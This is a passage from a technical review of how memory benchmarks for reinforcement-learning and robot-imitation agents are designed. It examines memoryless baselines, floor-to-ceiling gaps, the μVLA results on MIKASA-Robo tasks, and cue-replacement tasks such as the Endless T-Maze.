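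The disagreement is partly about words, since a trace can be both a memory and a weakness. The wide corridor showed both, because the agent's position served as its memory and a push from outside easily changed it. Martin and colleagues did not change a path after training to see whether the agent's choices followed it.

How reliable a trace is compared with internal state depends partly on what the trace records. *Externalizing Internal State* argues for putting markers in a robot's environment because internal records need updating whenever the world changes, whereas the world already contains the latest information. This is right for facts about the present. If someone closes a door, a robot that looks at the door will be correct, and one that relies on its memory of the door being open will be wrong. The wall in the corridor is different because it only stands for a fact about the past,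 and moving the agent doesn't change that fact.

How much memory the environment can supply also depends on the disturbance. Mahato and colleagues changed the speed of the falling balls after evolution had finished, from half to twice the original. The agents with markers coped best and the networks that used earlier readings coped worst, perhaps because each reading reached the networks after a fixed delay, whereas a marker stays in place however long the ball takes to fall. But Mahato and colleagues expect markers to cause trouble when several agents share a space, because an agent could mistake another's markers for its own. Shared marks helped Stewart and Chandrasekharan's agents because all of them were looking for the same two places.

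## Memory benchmarks that memoryless agents can solve

Researchers compare kinds of memory on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored the same way. If an agent can pass a benchmark task by reading traces in its surroundings, a high score doesn't show that it remembers anything. The simplest check is to train a memoryless agent on the same task and report its score alongside those of the agents with memory.

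Guessing is the baseline for a memoryless agent's score. Osband and colleagues build this baseline into their simplified T-maze, where a run passes only if the agent's average shortfall from the best possible reward is less than 75 percent of a random agent's. When a memoryless agent does much better than guessing, either its observations contain the answer or it can earn the reward without knowing the answer.

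Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Memory Policy*, trained robot policies by imitation on two tasks that differ in this respect. In one, a simulated robot has five attempts to fling a cloth of unknown mass so that its far edge lands on a target, and the last three attempts must all succeed. The robot is meant to adjust its speed after each attempt. A policy without history used a medium speed every time, which suits cloths of medium mass, and succeeded in 54 percent of episodes.

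In the other task, a real robot casts an object that slides on one of two surfaces. The best speed is 1.4 metres per second for one surface and 2.2 for the other. The policy without history converged on 1.8, which suits neither, and failed in 95 percent of episodes. A designer can therefore keep the memoryless score low by choosing hidden values so far apart that no intermediate action works.

### The floor, the ceiling and the gap

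Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if agents that receive more information about the task's state do better than agents that receive less, with other factors roughly equal. The floor is the score of a memoryless agent with the ordinary observations. The ceiling is the score of an agent that receives either the full state or a "perfect memory" observation, which includes what the agent has already found out. An agent that learns to remember should score between the two.

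Tao and colleagues' main example is the game Battleship, on a 10 by 10 board with four hidden ships that cover 14 cells. The ordinary observation shows the agent only where it last fired and whether it hit. With perfect memory, the agent sees a grid of all its hits and misses. The full state also shows the ships, so an agent given it needs only 14 shots. Memory alone could not match that, because past shots don't reveal exactly where the remaining ships are. Tao and colleagues therefore use a more realistic ceiling for this game, the average score of a computed policy that makes the best use of the hits and misses.

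The rules of their version also help the memoryless agent. The program records the agent's shots and blocks any repeats. An agent that fires at random without repeating a shot needs 14 × 101/15, or about 94, shots on average to sink everything. If it could repeat shots, it would need about 325. The floor in this game is therefore the score of a memoryless agent that can't repeat shots.

A gap below a full-state ceiling doesn't prove that memory would help. If an agent has to guess which of two cups hides a ball it never saw, it succeeds half the time, while an agent with the full state always succeeds. Memory can't close this gap because there is nothing to remember. A perfect-memory ceiling avoids this problem. Tao and colleagues also have more direct evidence that memory helps on their benchmark, POBAX, where all three memory methods they tested scored between the floor and the ceiling.

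The score achieved with perfect-memory observations can underestimate how well an agent with memory could do. In RockSample, a rover uses an unreliable sensor to check which rocks are worth collecting, and the perfect-memory observation shows only the latest reading for each rock. An agent that remembered several readings of the same rock could combine them and exceed that score.

Designers can also create a gap by hiding more of the state. Tao and colleagues did this with Crafter, a survival game, by cropping the player's inventory out of the picture. The agent can partly make up for this by remembering what it has collected.

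### When recurrence helps for other reasons

In masked continuous control, a simulated body has to move while the observation hides either the positions or the speeds of its joints. Across 30 training runs, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents that saw only one of the two usually did better than memoryless agents that saw both, although one would expect the reverse. For example, recurrent agents that saw only positions did better on the Ant and Walker bodies than memoryless agents with the full state.

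The full state contains everything needed to choose the best action, so a lack of memory can't explain why the memoryless agents did worse. Their networks were apparently worse at learning these tasks. The recurrent agents had a different arrangement of layers and received their own previous action as input. Comparing the two kinds of network only on masked observations would make these advantages look like a benefit of memory.

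Training a recurrent agent with the full state as well helps to separate the benefit of memory from the other advantages of recurrence. Suppose recurrence raises the score from 40 to 70 with masked observations, and from 65 to 85 with the full state. If the other advantages are about equally large in both cases, they account for about 20 of the 30 points gained with masked observations, which leaves about 10 for memory.

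Tao and colleagues used recurrent networks for some of their ceilings, including those for RockSample and the two masked tasks in POBAX, because these networks performed better even with full information. The floors came from memoryless networks, so the gaps between floor and ceiling on these tasks reflect the type of network as well as the information it received. For the two masked tasks, an earlier comparison had shown a gap between memoryless networks with and without the full state. Tao and colleagues report no such comparison for RockSample.

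Ordinary training settings also affect performance. In Walker with only speeds visible, widening the network's layers from 32 to 64 and then 256 units improved performance each time, though by less at the larger sizes. In a maze, agents generally learned better when they trained on 256 copies of the environment at once instead of 64, with the same total number of steps. With more copies, the agent updates its network less often, but each update draws on more varied experience.

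A recurrent agent may beat a memoryless one because it has a wider network or a more suitable training setup. Poor settings can also hide a real benefit from memory. Results from an earlier benchmark, POPGym, implied that memory doesn't help in games such as Battleship. Tao and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to differences in testing and to studies that left settings at their defaults. They recommend fixing the general settings for each task so that all agents can learn, then tuning settings such as the learning rate separately for each method.

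### One average over five robot tasks

*μVLA* (2026) shows how an average can hide the difference between tasks that need memory and tasks that don't. The study starts from OpenVLA-OFT, a pretrained memoryless policy that turns camera images, the arm's position and a written instruction into robot movements. The researchers added up to 64 memory vectors, which the network reads and rewrites at every step, and trained the result by imitation on five simulated tasks from the MIKASA-Robo benchmark:

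- ShellGamePush: see which of three cups hides a ball, wait, then push that cup.
- InterceptMedium: work out the path of a rolling ball and deflect it towards a target.
- TakeItBack: push a cube onto a target and, when the target changes colour, return the cube to where it started.
- RememberColor5: see a coloured cube, wait, then touch the cube of the same colour among five.
- RememberShapeAndColor3x3: do the same with nine objects that differ in shape and colour.

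The table gives success rates over 100 episodes per task. The plain baseline learned from individual steps in shuffled order. The second baseline is also memoryless, but it learned from episodes in their original order, as the recurrent policies did. The last column gives results for a memoryless policy that also receives the episode's first image at every step.

| Task | Plain baseline | Baseline, episodes in order | Best recurrent policy | Baseline with first image |
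|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShellGamePush | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| InterceptMedium | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| TakeItBack | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| RememberColor5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| RememberShapeAndColor3x3 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The average doubles from 0.42 to 0.84. The gains on the five tasks, in the order of the table, are 0.12, 0.11, 0.16, 0.89 and 0.83. The last two tasks account for 1.72 of the total gain of 2.11, or about four fifths. They account for 86 percent of the gain over the baseline that learned from episodes in order, which is the fairer comparison.

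On these two tasks, the plain baseline scored lower than a memoryless policy could. With five cubes, a robot that always touched the red one would score about 0.20, but the baseline scored only 0.04. Its training rewards a single movement close to the demonstrated one, so without knowing the colour it may have aimed between the cubes and missed them all. With nine objects, guessing would score 0.11. Measured against these guessing scores, the gains from memory shrink to 0.73 and 0.75, which is still about four fifths of the total.

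In ShellGamePush, by contrast, guessing would succeed a third of the time, and the plain baseline succeeded 83 percent of the time. A different memoryless policy, π₀.₅, scored 0.86 there and 0.85 on TakeItBack, so the high scores are probably due to the tasks rather than to one network. The gap between 0.90 and 0.95 in ShellGamePush is small enough to be due to chance.

Tasks with such a high floor are of little use for comparing memories. Six recurrent versions with different memory sizes and update rules, each trained on all five tasks, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on TakeItBack but between 0.24 and 0.93 on RememberColor5. One version with a single memory vector scored 0.97 on TakeItBack and 0.24 on RememberColor5. Its TakeItBack score alone would suggest that one vector is almost as good as 64.

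In the two colour tasks, the first image contains the whole cue, so the policy given that image shows how well an agent with perfect memory could do. The best recurrent policy does almost as well. The first image is less useful in InterceptMedium because a single image doesn't show how fast the ball is rolling.

### Disturbing the memory of the recurrent policy

To test whether the best recurrent policy used its memory, the researchers replaced the memory with random numbers before every decision. Success fell from 94 to 9 percent on RememberColor5 and from 99 to 21 percent on TakeItBack. When they instead froze the memory at its value after the first step, the policy succeeded 36 percent of the time on RememberColor5, where the colour is visible from the start, but only 7 percent on InterceptMedium, where it has to follow a moving ball.

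The TakeItBack result is the most useful one for judging the benchmark, because the recurrent policy performed very poorly with random memory even though a memoryless policy solves the task 87 percent of the time. Like other ablations done after training, this one shows that the policy depends on its memory, but not that the task requires memory. A benchmark therefore needs a separately trained memoryless baseline even when disturbing the memory has a large effect.

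The demonstrations came from scripted programs with full access to the simulator, and *μVLA* considers whether the policy might have learned a fixed movement instead of using the cue. The paper cites the damage done by random memory as evidence against this, but that argument is weak because a meaningless memory could also stop a policy from carrying out a fixed movement. In a more convincing test, the researchers replaced all five colours in RememberColor5 with colours the policy had not been trained on. It still chose correctly 48 percent of the time, more than twice the rate for guessing, which a fixed movement could not explain.

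### Movements planned in advance

The study offers no direct explanation of why the memoryless baselines do so well on ShellGamePush and TakeItBack. One possibility is that they carry information in their planned movements. Like many robot policies, OpenVLA-OFT predicts several actions at a time, in this case eight. If the robot carries out all eight before it looks again, its actions are

aₜ₊ₕ = πₕ(oₜ) for h = 0, 1, …, 7

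where πₕ is the part of the policy that chooses the action h steps ahead. The last of these actions depends on an observation that is seven steps old. The list of actions still to be carried out is therefore a form of internal state, even though the network itself has no memory. It can hold information only until the list runs out.

The robot's movements during those steps can preserve the information for longer. In ShellGamePush, the robot sees the ball and the cups' positions at the same time, so it can plan a movement towards the correct cup. When it next looks, the ball is hidden, but its arm may already be nearer to that cup than to the others. If so, the planned movement would have left a trace of the ball's location in the arm's position.

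This can't work in the same way in RememberColor5, because the robot sees the colour before the five cubes appear and so can't yet plan to move towards the right one. The difference fits the baseline's scores on the two tasks. TakeItBack is harder to explain, because in the episode the study illustrates, the return begins at about step 18, long after a list made at the start has run out. But the robot can tell when to turn back from the change in the target's colour, and if the cube's starting places are close together, much the same return movement would often be good enough.

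*μVLA* varied the number of actions recurrent policies carried out before looking again, with their memory either working or set to zero. With the memory at zero and one action at a time, the best policy failed completely on TakeItBack and RememberColor5. On ShellGamePush and InterceptMedium, success partly recovered when the policies carried out eight actions at a time. The paper says that a stereotyped movement made without looking is enough on those two tasks, but it also attributes the pattern to a mismatch with training, where the memory changed at every step.

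That mismatch alone can greatly reduce performance. On LIBERO, a set of robot tasks in which the current observation shows everything relevant, carrying out eight actions at a time reduced a recurrent policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 95.8 to 5.4 percent. The experiment therefore can't show how much information the planned movements carried.

A more direct test would run the memoryless baselines with one action per decision and again with eight. It is unclear which setting the study used, because it says that the plain baseline carried out eight actions per decision but also that every method took a new observation after each action. If success on ShellGamePush fell sharply with one action per decision, planned movements would be the likely explanation; otherwise, the arm's position or the scoring would be more likely. The benchmark counts an episode as successful if the robot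 meets the goal at any point, so a robot that pushes a wrong cup first might still pass.

### Keeping the answer out of the robot's posture

Gao and colleagues designed their tasks so that a robot's posture would not reveal what it had to remember. In Discrete Place Back, the robot picks up a cube from one of four bins, holds it in the air for two seconds and returns it to the same bin. If the robot lifted the cube and waited, its arm would still be above the correct bin after the pause, so a memoryless policy would only have to lower the arm.

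In the demonstrations, the robot therefore always pauses in the same position, although the starting, grasping and dropping positions vary. Gao and colleagues say they fixed the pausing position to avoid leaking information to the policy without memory.

Objects can also reveal the answer. In a task with a real cup and saucer, the robot puts the cup on the saucer and later returns it to where it started. If the handle's direction had depended on the starting place, a policy could have read the starting place from the handle instead of remembering it. For each position of the saucer, Gao and colleagues therefore made the handle point the same way wherever the cup started.

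Fixing the demonstrations works for imitation because the policy learns to pause where the demonstrator paused. It would not be enough in reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn that a different position helps it. There, the environment has to enforce the restriction, as when Fan and Obst locked their robot arm while the puck was visible. Even an imitating robot may stop slightly to one side depending on where it came from. A classifier like the one Na and colleagues trained could check for this at the end of the pause.

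Policies with too little history failed in different ways, both in this task and in a similar one that depends on colour. A policy with no history never chose a bin. It carried out 0.8 seconds of movement at a time and had no way to tell how long it had been waiting, so it kept planning more waiting until the episode ended. A policy that received the last 16 steps stopped waiting but put the cube in a random bin. One with 120 steps of history succeeded every time in the colour task.

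The complete failure of the policy with no history therefore shows only that it couldn't time the pause. The policy with 16 steps of history is a better baseline for testing whether a policy remembers the bin, because it reaches the choice and then has to guess.

### Cues that replace earlier cues

A benchmark can also lower the score a memoryless agent can reach by making the agent replace old cues with new ones, as in the Endless T-Maze of *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent sees a left or right cue at the first step of each corridor, and after that it sees only how far along the corridor it is. An agent that always kept its first cue would be right at the first junction but no better than chance at the others.

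An agent that guesses passes n junctions with probability 1/2ⁿ. The table compares this with the success rates of a memoryless agent and an LSTM agent, both trained by reinforcement learning. The corridors were either all 5 steps long or had random lengths of up to 5 steps.

| Corridors | Guessing | Memoryless, fixed length | Memoryless, random length | LSTM, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
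| 3 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With ten corridors, luck no longer noticeably affects the score. When every corridor has the same length, an agent can learn to act on whatever it saw a fixed number of steps earlier, without learning to replace an old cue with a new one. Random lengths remove this shortcut. FFM, a memory design whose contents fade in a regular way, always succeeded with five corridors of fixed length but only 3 percent of the time when the lengths varied.

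The memoryless agent's score of 0.26 on a single corridor of random length is too low to be a proper baseline. An agent that walks to the junction and always turns left would score 0.50, so the memoryless agent had not learned to do even that reliably. The LSTM agent used different training software and a starting learning rate six times higher, so memory was not the only difference between the two agents.

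Even when cues are replaced, a memoryless agent in a two-lane corridor could off-load each one by choosing a lane to match it. The Endless T-Maze prevents this because the agent's observation at the junction is the same whichever way the cue pointed.

The same study includes a harder set of tasks, Color-Cubes, in which the agent has to visit three coloured cubes on a small grid in a given order while the other cubes sometimes jump to new places. The agent sees the cubes' colours only at certain moments, so it has to update what it remembers about one cube without losing track of the rest. Every agent scored zero on the two harder versions, with or without memory, so those versions were too difficult to show whether memory helps.

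*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that these kinds of memory fail on tasks that require more than forgetting old information. But the study doesn't report a score on these tasks for an agent that can always see the colours and positions of all the cubes. Such an agent might also have scored zero, in which case the difficulty would lie in learning the task rather than in remembering the cubes.
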